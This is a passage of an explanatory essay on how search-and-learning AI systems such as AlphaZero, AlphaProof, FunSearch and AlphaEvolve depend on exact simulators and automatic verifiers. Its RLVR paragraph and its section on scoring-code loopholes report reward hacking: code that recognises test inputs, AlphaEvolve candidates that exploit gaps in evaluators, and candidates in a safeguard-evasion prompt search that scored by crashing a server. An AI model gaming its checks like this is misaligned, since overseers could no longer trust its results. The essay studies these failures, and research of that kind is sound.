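# Dependence of search-and-learning AI systems on exact simulators and automatic verifiers

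## The argument and the parts of the systems it concerns

A search-and-learning system is an AI program in which a learned model proposes options, a search tries many of them, and the resulting scores guide further search or training. Google DeepMind built four of the best known: AlphaZero, which learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself; AlphaProof, which writes mathematical proofs in a language that a computer can check; and FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, in which a language model writes programs and another program runs and scores them. In all four cases, the rules were exact or a machine could grade every attempt. A common argument is that the method suits such problems and won't produce skill at strategy, politics or persuasion, where nobody can write down the rules and no program can grade a plan. This conclusion is plausible, but it depends on several separate claims, some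 of which have much better evidence than others.

### The loop in a small game

In a simple game, two players take turns removing one, two or three stones from a pile of nine, and whoever takes the last stone wins. A system that learns this game has a *policy*, which proposes moves and at first gives every legal move the same probability. Its *simulator* returns the next state for any move. Here the simulator only does subtraction, and it counts as an *exact simulator* because it is never wrong. An *evaluator* scores the result, here by the fixed rule that whoever took the last stone wins. The *search* uses the other parts to look ahead, simulating a proposed move, then a proposed reply, and so on until there is a score to compare.

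Suppose five stones remain. The search tries taking three, which leaves two, and the opponent takes both and wins. Taking two leaves three, with the same result. Taking one leaves four, and every reply then loses because it leaves one to three stones, all of which the player can take. The system then updates its policy so that taking one from a pile of five becomes more probable. When a later search looks ahead from nine stones, it passes through piles of five, where the policy now favors the right move, so the same amount of computation can look further ahead. After enough rounds, the policy has learned to always leave the opponent a multiple of four, and it plays well without search.

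The evaluator can be a fixed rule, a trained network, a person or a measured result in the world. It is an *automatic verifier* when it is a program that decides correctness by fixed rules, such as a proof checker or a suite of software tests. In some problems, the simulator and the evaluator are a single program that runs a candidate and returns a number. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, by the AI researcher Jason Wei (2025), gives the example of finding the smallest hexagon that will hold eleven unit hexagons, and describes AlphaEvolve as a very clever form of guess-and-check.

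Much the same loop now trains language models. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), a model attempts a task many times, a program marks each attempt, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The tasks are typically mathematics problems with known answers or coding problems with tests. This kind of training can lead to *reward hacking*, which means raising the score without achieving what the score is meant to measure. That cannot happen in the stone game, because taking the last stone is the whole goal, but a coding agent rewarded for passing tests can write code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs.

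### The argument in premises

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. The successes of search-and-learning systems all came in domains with exact rules or automatic verifiers.
2. The method needs exact rules or automatic verifiers.
3. Strategy and persuasion have neither.
4. So the method will not transfer to strategy and persuasion.

The first premise fits the four systems well. In *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research*, Li (2026) compares several families of AI research system and credits AlphaEvolve and AlphaProof with much stronger grounds for their results, provided tests or proof checkers can judge the candidates. But these successes don't show that the method needs exact simulators or automatic verifiers. Researchers like problems on which they can measure progress, so early successes would cluster in checkable domains even if the method could work with much less.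 The argument therefore depends mostly on the second premise, which the first only suggests.

The third premise is also less secure than it sounds, because strategic problems sometimes do have a clear result. A trial ends in a verdict and an election ends in a vote count, and few results are harder to dispute.

The argument concerns which tasks the loop can run on, so it doesn't establish the forecast people usually draw from it, that models won't become good at other tasks. Even if nobody can run the loop on election campaigns, a model might still become good at them through *transfer*, that is, by improving on one kind of task because of training on another.

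### Four requirements that often travel together

An exact simulator provides two different things, the true next state and the ability to return to the same starting point and try again any number of times. An automatic verifier provides a score that accurately reflects the goal and takes little time and few resources to obtain, but a score can have one of these properties without the other.

The real world has exact transitions by definition, but nobody can rewind it. A physics simulator for robots can be rewound but is slightly wrong. Clicks on a news feed arrive in seconds and by the million, but they poorly measure whether readers were glad they clicked. Wei gives an example in which the only problems are delay and cost. Anyone can propose a diet of nothing but bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it benefits a general population would take years. Cotra and Narayanan discuss another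 difficulty of learning from the world in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* Developers of self-driving cars or travel-booking agents have to wait for failures to occur, and people may not want to be test subjects in the meantime.

| Setting | True next state | Can be replayed | Score faithful to the goal | Score cheap and fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stone game | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Coding task with tests | Yes | Yes | As good as the tests | Yes |
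| Robot in a physics simulator | Approximately | Yes | Depends on the simulator | Yes |
| Order on a live shopping site | Yes | No | Yes | Fairly |
| News feed ranked by clicks | Yes | No | Partly | Yes |
| Election campaign | Yes | No | Yes, if winning is the goal | No |

A substitute for one missing part of a system may not make up for the lack of another. For example, a better model of voters would help a campaign system practice, but it would not establish whether the simulated votes resemble real ones.

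The systems also differ in when they need a simulator or verifier. AlphaZero uses the rules of the game both in training and in play, where it searches before every move. A language model trained with RLVR needs the checker only during training, and can afterwards answer questions that no program will mark. AlphaEvolve needs its evaluator in use, because the user wants one excellent answer to one unsolved problem. Wei points out that fitting too closely to a single problem, a fault in ordinary machine learning, does no harm when that problem is the only one of interest. So "this domain has no verifier" can mean that a system cannot practise there, or that it cannot check its answer when it has to decide. A barrister, for example, can practise in mock trials but has no way to check a decision while making it in court.

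### Wei, Karpathy and Patel

Wei's "verifier's law" is the best-known statement of the link between checking and training. In his wording, the ease of training AI on a task "is proportional to how verifiable the task is", and AI will solve every task that is both possible to solve and easy to verify. He breaks verifiability into five properties:

- objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is;
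- speed: checking a solution takes seconds;
- scale: many solutions can go through the check at once;
- low noise: the result of the check tracks the real quality of the solution closely;
- continuous reward: it is easy to rank many solutions to the same problem from better to worse.

He attributes this to neural networks learning most when they can take many training steps and each step provides a lot of signal. He says progress has been much faster in the digital world than in the physical one for the same reason.

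His main evidence is that most proposed AI benchmarks were easy to verify and have since been solved. This supports the claim that AI will solve easy-to-verify tasks, but it is weak evidence about hard-to-verify ones. As he notes, a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular, so few such benchmarks exist for comparison. The argument about strategy needs evidence about hard-to-verify tasks, because premise 2 is that easy verification is necessary for AI to solve a task, and his claim is only that it is sufficient. Only the proportionality claim bears on hard-to-verify tasks, and it predicts that training AI on them will be difficult, not impossible.

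Wei also treats verifiability as something people can improve. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to mark, and a broad set of test cases saves people from having to check code by reading it. If Wei is right, premise 3 could be true of a domain at one date and stop being true after enough preparatory work.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, gave a shorter list of conditions in a November 2025 post that MarketNews republished. His conditions concern how far an AI can practise a task. The environment has to be resettable, so that a new attempt can start; efficient, so that many attempts are possible; and rewardable, so that an automated process can score each one. His list includes neither exact rules nor a faithful score, although a system that practises against a bad score will get better at the wrong thing. Karpathy says that skill at tasks that fail these conditions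 has to come from generalization, which he is unsure about ("fingers crossed"), or from weaker means such as imitation.

In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) emphasizes the ability to reset a task and repeat it. He notes that it is easy to check whether an AI has operated a computer correctly, since an item ordered from an online shop is either on its way or not. Yet as of June 2026, progress on computer use had been much slower than progress on coding and mathematics. Patel argues that this is because a task must also be "grindable", meaning that developers can run many attempts in parallel against a deterministic simulator that they can replay. They can give a thousand coding agents identical copies of the same software project, but they can't send a thousand agents through the same Amazon checkout, because Amazon would detect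 the bots and block them.

This contradicts Wei, who writes that being able to verify solutions is equivalent to being able to create an environment for reinforcement learning. If Patel is right about computer use, the two are not equivalent. But the example doesn't isolate the cause. Patel lists others, including that models see far less high-quality visual material in their initial training and that an hour of video takes up as much of a model's working context as about a million tokens (word fragments) of text. He also expects developers to overcome the obstacle. They can build copies of Slack, Gmail and other common applications, which was slow manual work at the time, and he thinks computer use will advance quickly once AI can write faithful copies itself.

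He doesn't think that remedy extends to building a business, winning court cases, trading profitably or getting a candidate elected. Each attempt has to take place in the real world, and the result may take months or years. Nobody can rerun the same campaign thousands of times with small changes to find out which decision won it. Of the three statements, this one has the premises closest to the argument's, and it attributes the difficulty to slow results and the inability to replay attempts rather than to the absence of a score.

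The claim depends on how current models learn as well as on facts about elections. Patel says that models need bulk repetition because they learn so little from each example; he puts their efficiency at about a millionth of a human's. People learn politics from a handful of campaigns, and a system that learned as much from each attempt would need far less repetition. Most of his essay is about how to build such a system. He calls it an open empirical question whether RLVR in enough varied environments would produce general skill without these advances. Six months earlier, in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) took the laboratories' spending as a sign that they doubted models would soon learn on the job, since it would otherwise make little sense to pay for environments that teach a model to use Excel. He has since come to expect faster progress, and in *Responding to objections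 to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) says that he expects superintelligence by 2030.

### When checking is hard, and when easy checking doesn't help

All these accounts rely on the fact that, for many tasks, checking an answer takes much less work than producing it. Sudoku is the usual example. This asymmetry can disappear or reverse. Wei mentions adding two 900-digit numbers, where checking takes about as much work as doing the sum, and essays, where verifying every factual statement can take longer than writing the essay.

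How hard work is to check can depend on what the producer supplies with it. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but confirming from the product alone that it has exactly two prime factors is very hard, since no known fast method does this without finding them. If the producer also supplies the two primes, checking becomes easy again. Defenders of the asymmetry generalize from cases like this one. They argue that whoever receives the work can demand evidence with it and send back anything too obscure to check. That works well for claims that something exists. For example, a programmer can usually confirm a security flaw once somebody points it out. Confirming that a program contains no flaws is much harder, especially if its author wanted to hide one. Questions about plans tend to be of this kind, since there is no short proof that a strategy has nothing wrong with it.

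The other objection is that a problem can meet all four requirements in the table and still defeat AI. Finding the prime factors of a large number meets them: the rules are exact, attempts are free and repeatable, and one multiplication checks the answer. Yet AI has not learned to factor the numbers that protect internet traffic. An Anthropic engineer used the company's Claude model to help factor a 270-digit number in September 2026, but Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026) attributes the result to coordinated computing capacity, not a new algorithm. In November, Google DeepMind's agents, working with cryptographers, found cheaper attacks on old 1,024-bit keys, but keys of 2,048 bits and more remain secure, as Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*. Rumours of something bigger followed,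 and on December 2 the US government warned that frontier models were getting closer to cracking widely used encryption. The next day, Geller (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that experts saw no evidence that AI had done so.

Factoring has no score that distinguishes a near miss from a hopeless guess. All wrong factors fail equally, so a learner has almost nothing to compare across a thousand failures. A graded score is the fifth property on Wei's list, and he restricts his law to tasks that are possible to solve. Factoring therefore refutes the slogan that AI will learn whatever a program can check, but it does not quite refute Wei. He suggests that averaging pass-or-fail results over many problems can substitute for a graded score. For factoring, that average would rise on small numbers and then stay at zero on large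 ones. How people pose a problem can determine whether the learner gets a useful score. A search over factoring *methods* has one, because a method that runs five per cent faster is measurably better.

### How good the evaluator has to be

A rival view rejects premise 2. It holds that an inexact, even mediocre, evaluator is enough if it judges answers somewhat better than the proposer produces them. Suppose that a proposer gives a good answer with probability *p*, and that an evaluator comparing a good answer with a bad one prefers the good one with probability *q*. If the system draws two answers and keeps the one the evaluator prefers, the kept answer is good with probability *p*² + 2*p*(1 − *p*)*q*. This exceeds *p* by *p*(1 − *p*)(2*q* − 1), so any *q* above one half gives a gain. With *p* at 0.2 and *q* at 0.6, one round raises the share of good answers from 20 to 23.2 per cent, and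 a system that trains successfully on the kept answers starts the next round at that higher share.

However, *q* may change during training. Suppose the evaluator reliably prefers a few of the bad answers to good ones, perhaps because they are longer or more confident. Selection then increases their share with every round, and a harder search finds them sooner. This is reward hacking, and it can make an evaluator that was right 60 per cent of the time on the first day's answers wrong most of the time on the hundredth day's. The rival view therefore requires the evaluator to keep its initial advantage on the answers that the improved proposer produces.

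People who hold this view often cite AlphaZero, whose search does turn rough guesses into slightly better moves for the policy to learn from. But AlphaZero also had the exact rules of the game for every line it searched, and its games ended in real wins and losses that corrected its estimates. A network trained on human preferences gets no such corrections unless somebody keeps supplying them.

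## Exact rules and exact checks in four systems

### AlphaZero

AlphaZero's neural network takes a position in chess, shogi or Go and returns a probability for each legal move (the *policy*) and an estimate of the game's outcome (the *value*). Both outputs are guesses, and before training they are useless. They become useful because a tree search combines them with the exact rules of the game.

Before each move, the search starts at the current position and works down a tree of possible continuations. At each position *s*, it follows the move *a* with the highest value of

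*Q*(*s*, *a*) + *c* · *P*(*s*, *a*) · √*N*(*s*) / (1 + *N*(*s*, *a*)).

*Q*(*s*, *a*) is the average result the search has got from the move so far, and *P*(*s*, *a*) is the probability the policy gives it. *N*(*s*, *a*) is the number of times the search has tried the move, and *N*(*s*) is the total of these counts for all the moves in the position. The number *c* sets how strongly the search favours moves it has tried less often.

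Suppose the search has tried move A eight times, with an average result of 0.55, and move B once, with a result of 0.50. The policy gives A a probability of 0.6 and B a probability of 0.3, and *c* is 1. Then A scores 0.55 + 0.6 × 3/9 = 0.75 and B scores 0.50 + 0.3 × 3/2 = 0.95, so the search tries B. If that attempt lowers B's average to 0.20, B's score falls to about 0.52 and the search returns to A.

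Eventually the search reaches a position not yet in the tree. The rules determine the exact position and its legal moves, and the network supplies the move probabilities and the value. If the game is over, the rules supply the true result instead. The search passes that value or result back up the path it took, updates the averages and starts again from the top of the tree. After hundreds of passes, AlphaZero plays a move that the search visited often.

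AlphaZero trains by playing against itself. It adjusts the policy towards the search's visit counts and the value towards the final result of the game. The visit counts still depend on the network's guesses, which the search improves by looking ahead, but the result depends only on the rules. In 2018 the developers reported that AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest in a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, a leading conventional chess program.

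The rules ensure that every line the search examines is legal, but the program has to estimate the value of any line that stops before the end of the game. Those estimates are reliable only for positions like those in training, and people have since beaten strong Go programs by playing in unusual ways. A later system, MuZero, showed that the search can run on a learned model instead of the rules.

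### AlphaProof

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) explains how AlphaProof applies nearly the same search to mathematics. AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean, a language that a computer can check. A position is the list of current assumptions and remaining goals, and a move is a *tactic*, a short command that might split a goal in two or apply a known theorem. Lean either rejects the tactic or returns the new list of goals, so it serves the same purpose as the rules of chess. Lean's kernel, a small trusted program, also checks the finished proof and accepts it only if every step is valid.

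Each tactic subtracts one point, so the value of a position is minus the number of steps still needed. The search converts this into *Q* = γ^(n − 1), where n is the number of steps and γ is below one. If γ were 0.9, a goal one step from proof would score 1 and a goal eleven steps away would score about 0.35. When a tactic splits a goal into several parts, all of them need proofs, so AlphaProof uses the value of the part that needs the most steps and works on that part first.

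AlphaProof never has to commit to a step, because it has no opponent and can save any position and return to it later. It extends a single search tree until it finds a proof or uses up its computing budget. While it works on one goal, a placeholder stands in for proofs of the others, and a finished proof that still relied on that placeholder would be invalid. To rule this out, the developers run every finished proof through the standard Lean program and confirm that it uses only Lean's three usual axioms.

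A theorem prover needs a supply of statements to prove, whereas a chess program can get all the practice it needs by playing itself from a single starting position. The developers trained a version of Google's Gemini model to translate about one million problems from ordinary language into Lean, producing about 80 million statements, with many versions of each problem. The translations were often wrong. A panel of Lean experts accepted 60 per cent of the model's translations of 50 representative problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), with 81 per cent accepted in algebra and 33 per cent in combinatorics.

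These translation errors did little harm in training, because AlphaProof tries to prove or disprove each statement, and a mistranslated problem is still a definite statement that it can practise on. Lean checks proofs of such statements as reliably as any others. Translating the problems into a form that Lean could check took about 100,000 TPU-days (a TPU is one of Google's AI chips), more than the 80,000 used for the main training run.

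Lean grades each proof only as pass or fail, and as in factoring, that gives a learner little to work with. AlphaProof works around this by training on problems of varied difficulty. Its network learns only from successful proofs and disproofs, and the training system favours problems that AlphaProof solves on some attempts but not others. For a problem that remains too hard, Gemini writes hundreds of thousands of variants, such as simpler cases, generalizations and possible intermediate results. AlphaProof then trains on the variants and the original problem, and Lean grades every attempt.

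On 258 past IMO problems outside geometry, AlphaProof solved 33.2 per cent with two TPU-minutes per problem and 43.7 per cent with twelve TPU-hours of search. Training on variants of each problem, at an average of 500 TPU-days per problem, raised the share to 58.3 per cent. AlphaProof solved about three quarters of the number theory problems and a fifth of the combinatorics problems, although Lean checks proofs equally well in both fields.

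At the 2024 IMO, experts translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand as soon as the organizers released them. Their attempts to translate one of the combinatorics problems failed on the first day. In a side test, the automatic translator correctly translated three of the five, the same three that AlphaProof went on to solve. Some problems asked for an answer, such as all functions with a certain property, as well as a proof. For these, Gemini guessed 500 answers and AlphaProof tried to refute them. AlphaProof quickly eliminated 99 and 98 per cent of the wrong guesses on two problems but only 7 per cent on a third.

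AlphaProof's three proofs each took two to three days, and a separate program, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. The two programs together scored 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal result one point short of gold. Two mathematicians marked the proofs and gave them full points, but the proofs' correctness did not depend on anyone's opinion. Translating the problems into Lean required human judgement, and the official marking judges had agreed that experts could do it.

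### FunSearch and the cap-set check

FunSearch, described in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023), does not train its language model and instead keeps improvements in a growing population of programs. The user supplies an "evaluate" function, which scores a solution, and usually a program skeleton with one function left to improve. The system then repeats the following steps.

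1. It draws two programs from the population, favouring high-scoring and short ones.
2. It puts them into a prompt in order of score, labelled as versions 0 and 1, and adds the empty heading of a version 2 for the model to complete.
3. It runs the new program and discards it if it crashes, takes too long or produces an invalid solution.
4. It scores the remaining programs and adds them to the population.

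FunSearch divides its population of programs into separate groups so that one early success does not take over the whole population. Every four hours, it deletes the programs in the worse half of the groups and restarts each of those groups from the best program of a surviving group. An experiment uses on the order of a million outputs from the language model. The search can work even if most of them are useless, because the evaluator filters those out.

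The best-known result concerns *cap sets*. In the two-dimensional version, the points are pairs of numbers from 0, 1 and 2, and addition is modulo 3, so 3 counts as 0. A cap set is a set of points in which no three different points add up to zero, and the aim is to make it as large as possible. The set (0,0), (0,1), (1,0), (1,1) is a cap set because its four triples add up to (1,1), (1,2), (2,1) and (2,2), none of which is zero. If a program adds (2,2), the set fails because (0,0) + (1,1) + (2,2) = (3,3), which counts as (0,0).

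The check works the same way in eight dimensions, where there are 6,561 points. For any two points, exactly one other point brings the sum to zero, so a program only has to go through the pairs and check whether that third point is in the set. A set of 512 points has about 131,000 pairs, which an ordinary computer can check in moments. Finding such a set is far harder, and Romera-Paredes and colleagues put the number of possibilities at around 3 to the power of 1,600.

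FunSearch evolved a short function that assigns each point a priority, instead of searching through these sets directly. The skeleton added points in order of priority, skipping any that would break the rule. This produced a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, when the previous record was 496. Only 4 of 140 runs found it, but one would have been enough, because anyone can confirm the result without trusting the language model or knowing how many runs failed.

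The second application is bin packing, in which items must be put into as few fixed-size containers as possible, with each item placed as it arrives. On simulated streams of 100,000 items, a standard rule that chooses the tightest fit used 3.79 per cent more containers than a theoretical minimum, while FunSearch's rule used 0.03 per cent more. The container count is exact for the simulated items, but a warehouse with a different mix of sizes would need its own test.

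Romera-Paredes and colleagues write that FunSearch works best with an efficient evaluator, a score that measures how much a solution has improved, and a program skeleton with an isolated part to evolve. They consider theorem proving out of scope because it is unclear how to score an unfinished proof. AlphaProof does prove theorems, but it had to learn its own estimate of the distance to a proof. The lack of a graded score can therefore make a domain unsuitable for one search-and-learning system but not for another.

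### AlphaEvolve

FunSearch evolves a single function of up to 20 lines. Its successor, *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), can change whole files of several hundred lines in any programming language. It uses stronger language models and needs thousands of outputs, where FunSearch used millions. Its evaluator can run for hours and return several scores. Users can add a score from a language model for qualities that are hard to program, such as simplicity. But they must still supply some automatic way to score a solution, which Novikov and colleagues say puts tasks requiring manual experiments out of scope.

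One of AlphaEvolve's first results was a faster way to multiply two four-by-four grids of numbers. The method taught in schools takes 64 multiplications, and a 1969 method by the mathematician Volker Strassen takes 49. AlphaEvolve found one that takes 48 and works for complex numbers. The programs it evolved searched for such methods with approximate arithmetic, which can produce a formula that is almost right. The evaluator therefore rounded every entry to the nearest whole or half number to get an exact formula. Novikov and colleagues also tested AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known construction on about 75 per cent of them and improved on it in about 20 per cent.

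AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule for Google's data centres, which helps decide which computing jobs run on which machines, had no such exact test. According to VentureBeat, AlphaEvolve scored candidate rules in a simulator of the data centres that used records of past workloads. Such a simulator only approximates the next day's jobs. Google then put the winning rule into service, and after more than a year of use, Google DeepMind (2025) reported that the rule was recovering on average 0.7 per cent of the company's worldwide computing resources.

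This is direct evidence against the premise that search-and-learning systems need exact rules or automatic verifiers. Google found the rule with an approximate simulator, then confirmed the gain by measuring it in production. It was a favourable case, though. The jobs people submit probably depend little on which machine ran the last one, so old records remain a fair test of a new rule. The rule was also simple, and Google could measure its effect on its own machines.

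### Loopholes in the scoring code

An automatic verifier checks exactly the condition its programmer wrote, which may not be the one they intended. The clearest evidence comes from mathematics, where a correct evaluator should be easiest to write. In *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) used AlphaEvolve on 67 problems and observed what they call a "cheating phenomenon", in which candidates exploited gaps in the scoring code instead of solving the problem.

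Some gaps arose because the code tested a condition only at selected points when it had to hold everywhere. Suppose a problem asks for a function that is never negative between 0 and 1, and the evaluator tests it at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The function cos(20π*x*) equals 1 at all eleven points and passes, yet it equals −1 halfway between each adjacent pair. A person would be unlikely to propose it by accident, but a search that tries thousands of programs and keeps whatever scores highest is much more likely to find something like it.

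*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes other loopholes, unrelated to mathematics, in which programs received a high score by returning a type of data the evaluation function did not expect. AlphaEvolve could not edit that function, but the function still mishandled inputs its author had not considered. The developers have since added a trial stage, in which users run their code before a long experiment, and an AI critic that looks for known kinds of reward hacking.

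In machine learning, chance can also make a score misleading. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, used AlphaEvolve to design *probes*, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity and flag requests for help with cyberattacks. After about 2,500 designs, the final probe had a weighted error of 2.53 per cent on separate test data, compared with 3.53 per cent for a probe of the kind the search started from. It was about as good as the best designs the researchers had made by hand. But the improvement was smaller than the scores during the search implied, because training the same probe twice gives slightly different results and the search had partly selected runs that scored well by chance.

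The researchers reduced this effect by training each design several times. They also recommend tracking measures that the search is not optimizing, and in their own work they often had to find out why those measures lagged behind the score. In a related experiment to find prompts that got past a model's safeguards, some candidates scored well by crashing the server, because the evaluator counted a missing reply as a success. Kramár and colleagues fixed this by counting missing replies as failures, and report that such surprises were common.

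The researchers could recover from these failures by inspecting the winning candidates, seeing what had gone wrong and running the search again with a better evaluator. So although the scoring was automatic, the final results also depended on people who could recognise a bad solution.

### Deciding what to score

Even an evaluator without loopholes can guide a search poorly. In one problem that Georgiev and colleagues studied, the goal was to arrange cylinders so that each touches all the others. The obvious score is the number of pairs that touch, but it gives no credit to pairs that nearly touch. A score based on the distances between the cylinders led to faster and more successful searches, although it has the same perfect solutions and differs only in how it ranks imperfect ones.

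How long this work takes depends on who does it. Georgiev and colleagues needed at most a few hours, on average, to set up a problem. Bäuerle and colleagues report that experts inside Google spent many months learning which formulations and constraints led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. For example, to find a better arrangement of spheres around a central sphere, the experts found it was better to ask for a program that improves an existing arrangement within a time limit than to ask for the arrangement itself, as a mathematician might at first. They also found it better to evolve the program and the arrangement together. Later users could start from what the experts had learned.

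Eleven mathematicians from outside Google then used AlphaEvolve for three months with a new interface that incorporated these lessons. They ran more than 2,300 experiments, or about 200 each. Bäuerle and colleagues found that users typically did not know at first exactly what they wanted to optimize. They figured it out by looking at what the system produced, then changed the evaluator and tried again. Several of the mathematicians' discoveries have led to published papers.

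Experts also influenced the search itself. Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve always did much better when a specialist in the problem used it. In one case, they first asked for a certain kind of small set without giving any hints, and the results fell well short of the best known. When they added that a smaller size was possible, without explaining how to reach it, AlphaEvolve immediately did better and eventually matched that size. The evaluator could score such sets all along, but the search did not find them without the hint.

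Mathematics has precise definitions, but people still have to turn them into a score that a search can follow. It is therefore too simple to say that search-and-learning systems work in mathematics because it comes with a verifier. In strategy or persuasion, people would have to create a score without precise definitions, and mistakes in it would be harder to notice.

### Proofs of the wrong statement

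Lean largely removes the problem of loopholes within a proof, but it cannot check whether the statement being proved is the one a mathematician meant. For example, Lean defines subtraction on the natural numbers so that the result is never below zero. This makes the statement that *n* − 1 + 1 = *n* for every natural number *n* false in Lean, although it looks obviously true. When *n* is 0, *n* − 1 is also 0, so the left side is 1.

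Contradictory assumptions are a worse error. Any conclusion follows from them, so a prover can produce a valid proof that has nothing to do with the intended problem. Hubert and colleagues found both false statements and contradictory assumptions in miniF2F, a standard set of competition problems in Lean, and tested AlphaProof on a corrected version. They also found faulty statements in a collection of problems from the Putnam, an American university competition. People had written the statements in both collections by hand.

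Mistranslating a problem into Lean does no harm in training, where AlphaProof needs only a large supply of statements whose proofs Lean can check. But a mistranslation is serious when somebody wants the answer to a particular question. The formal statement then has to match the question, and a person usually has to read it to make sure. This is still much less work than reading the proof, since the statement may be a few lines long and the proof many pages.

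A passed test may also support a narrower claim than the one researchers want to establish. In the same study, Georgiev and colleagues looked for small sets of points that contain a line in every direction, in spaces built from a prime number. They wanted a recipe that works for an infinite family of primes, but the evaluator could test only some of them. For three dimensions, AlphaEvolve found a good recipe, Google's Deep Think model wrote a proof, and AlphaProof translated it into Lean, which confirmed it. For four and five dimensions, the proofs were too difficult for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians had to check them by hand.

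For most problems, AlphaEvolve is also better suited to finding good solutions than to proving that they are the best possible. For example, it can produce a set of a certain size, but a higher score does not prove that no better set exists.

### Provers and program search in 2026

Lean provers have advanced well beyond AlphaProof's 2024 results, and *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) lists several that have. AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent each solved all twelve problems of the 2025 Putnam competition, and Seed-Prover 1.5 solved eleven. Harmonic's Aristotle, which combines tree search with informal reasoning, reached the gold-medal standard at the 2025 IMO, where other systems did so with proofs written in prose. Aristotle and AxiomProver have also each produced Lean versions of solutions to open problems posed by Paul Erdős.

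AlphaEvolve has moved further into areas where the score is a measurement. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve improved a model for correcting DNA sequencing errors, which reduced errors in detecting genetic variants by 30 per cent. Google also offers AlphaEvolve to cloud customers, who design their own metrics. Google Cloud cites a 10.4 per cent improvement in warehouse routing at FM Logistic. The retailer Coolblue used it for forecasting, with a metric that strictly penalizes forecasts that are too low. This reflects a judgement that running out of stock is worse than holding too much. The penalty is easy to compute, but another retailer could reasonably choose a different one.

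Some recent evaluators combine a measurement with tests. In *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs*, Gorantala, Tong and colleagues (2026) tried to speed up a method for computing on encrypted data without decrypting it. They timed each candidate on real chips and rejected any that gave wrong answers on randomly chosen inputs. Within 24 hours, AlphaEvolve made one central operation 2.5 times as fast. The largest gain came from deleting a conversion step, which was safe because the numbers always lay between 0 and 255.

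The time measurement is about as faithful as a score can be, since the goal was speed on those chips. The correctness tests are less conclusive because a program can pass every random test and still fail on an untested input, so a programmer reviews the winning code before it goes into the library. Gorantala and colleagues would like to replace part of this review with a program that confirms the old and new code always give the same results, but they call this an unsolved research problem.

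A newer system, described in *EPOCH* (Guo, Mo and colleagues, 2026), is designed to build such caution into the search. It separates a candidate's score from the claim that the score supports. Before the search begins, the user specifies which tests apply and which claims a successful result would justify. The system then looks for counterexamples to promising candidates. At the end, it freezes the winner and runs it on test inputs not used in the search, and the result cannot affect the selection.

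On twelve programming tasks, EPOCH averaged 0.65 during development, compared with 0.53 for the best rival. On inputs not used during development, which covered seven tasks, its average lead over that rival was 0.04. The two comparisons cover different sets of programs, so the drop from 0.12 to 0.04 does not measure how much of the lead was illusory. The problem is clearer on one task, in which a program breaks a large table of numbers into two smaller ones. EPOCH's gain on this task was among its largest during development, but on the unused inputs it trailed by 0.27.

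## Learned models and built replicas in place of the rules

AlphaZero's search applies the rules of the game to every move it considers, but most real problems come without such rules. Developers have tried two substitutes. One is a *learned model*, a network that predicts the result of each action. The other is a *replica* that programmers write as ordinary software, such as a working copy of a hotel's booking system. A system can reset either one and practise any number of times, but neither is certain to behave like the original.

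### MuZero's learned rules

Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replaced the rules inside AlphaZero's search with a neural network. Their system, MuZero, has three parts:

- The *representation function* turns recent observations, such as board positions or screen images, into a set of numbers called a hidden state.
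- The *dynamics function* takes a hidden state and a possible action, and returns the next hidden state and the immediate reward.
- The *prediction function* takes a hidden state and returns a policy and a value, as AlphaZero's network does for a real position.

To look two moves ahead, the search applies the representation function once and the dynamics function twice, then gets a value from the prediction function. Otherwise it works much like AlphaZero's search, with 800 passes before each move in board games.

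Training starts from a position in a game that MuZero has already played. The network receives that position and the next five moves, and predicts the policy, value and reward at each step. The policy target is the same as AlphaZero's, and so is the value target in board games. The reward target is the reward MuZero received. Atari games are longer, so their value target is the points scored over the next several steps plus the search's estimate of the points after that.

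The hidden state only has to support good predictions of moves, rewards and results. Training doesn't require it to describe the board or the screen, so the network can ignore anything that doesn't affect those predictions, such as a decorative background.

MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go, with less computation per position. It also set a new record across 57 Atari games, beating the previous best system on 42 of them. In Go, MuZero played as well with its learned model as a search with the true rules, even when it searched for ten seconds per move, about a hundred times longer than in training. In Atari, performance stopped improving at around 100 search passes per move, which Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest was because the learned model was less accurate.

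MuZero planned without the rules, but it learned from games played under them. The real environment supplied the legal moves at the start of each search, though not deeper in the tree. It also ran every training game and provided the points and final result. MuZero's record Atari result took 20 billion frames, or more than ten years of continuous play at normal speed. MuZero is therefore good evidence that search can work without an exact simulator, but not that a system can learn without a great deal of practice in the real environment.

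### Dreamer and the Minecraft diamonds

The Dreamer systems rely more heavily on the learned model, because their policies are trained inside it. The model predicts the sequence of events and rewards that would follow from the policy's actions, and reinforcement learning improves the policy as if those events had happened.

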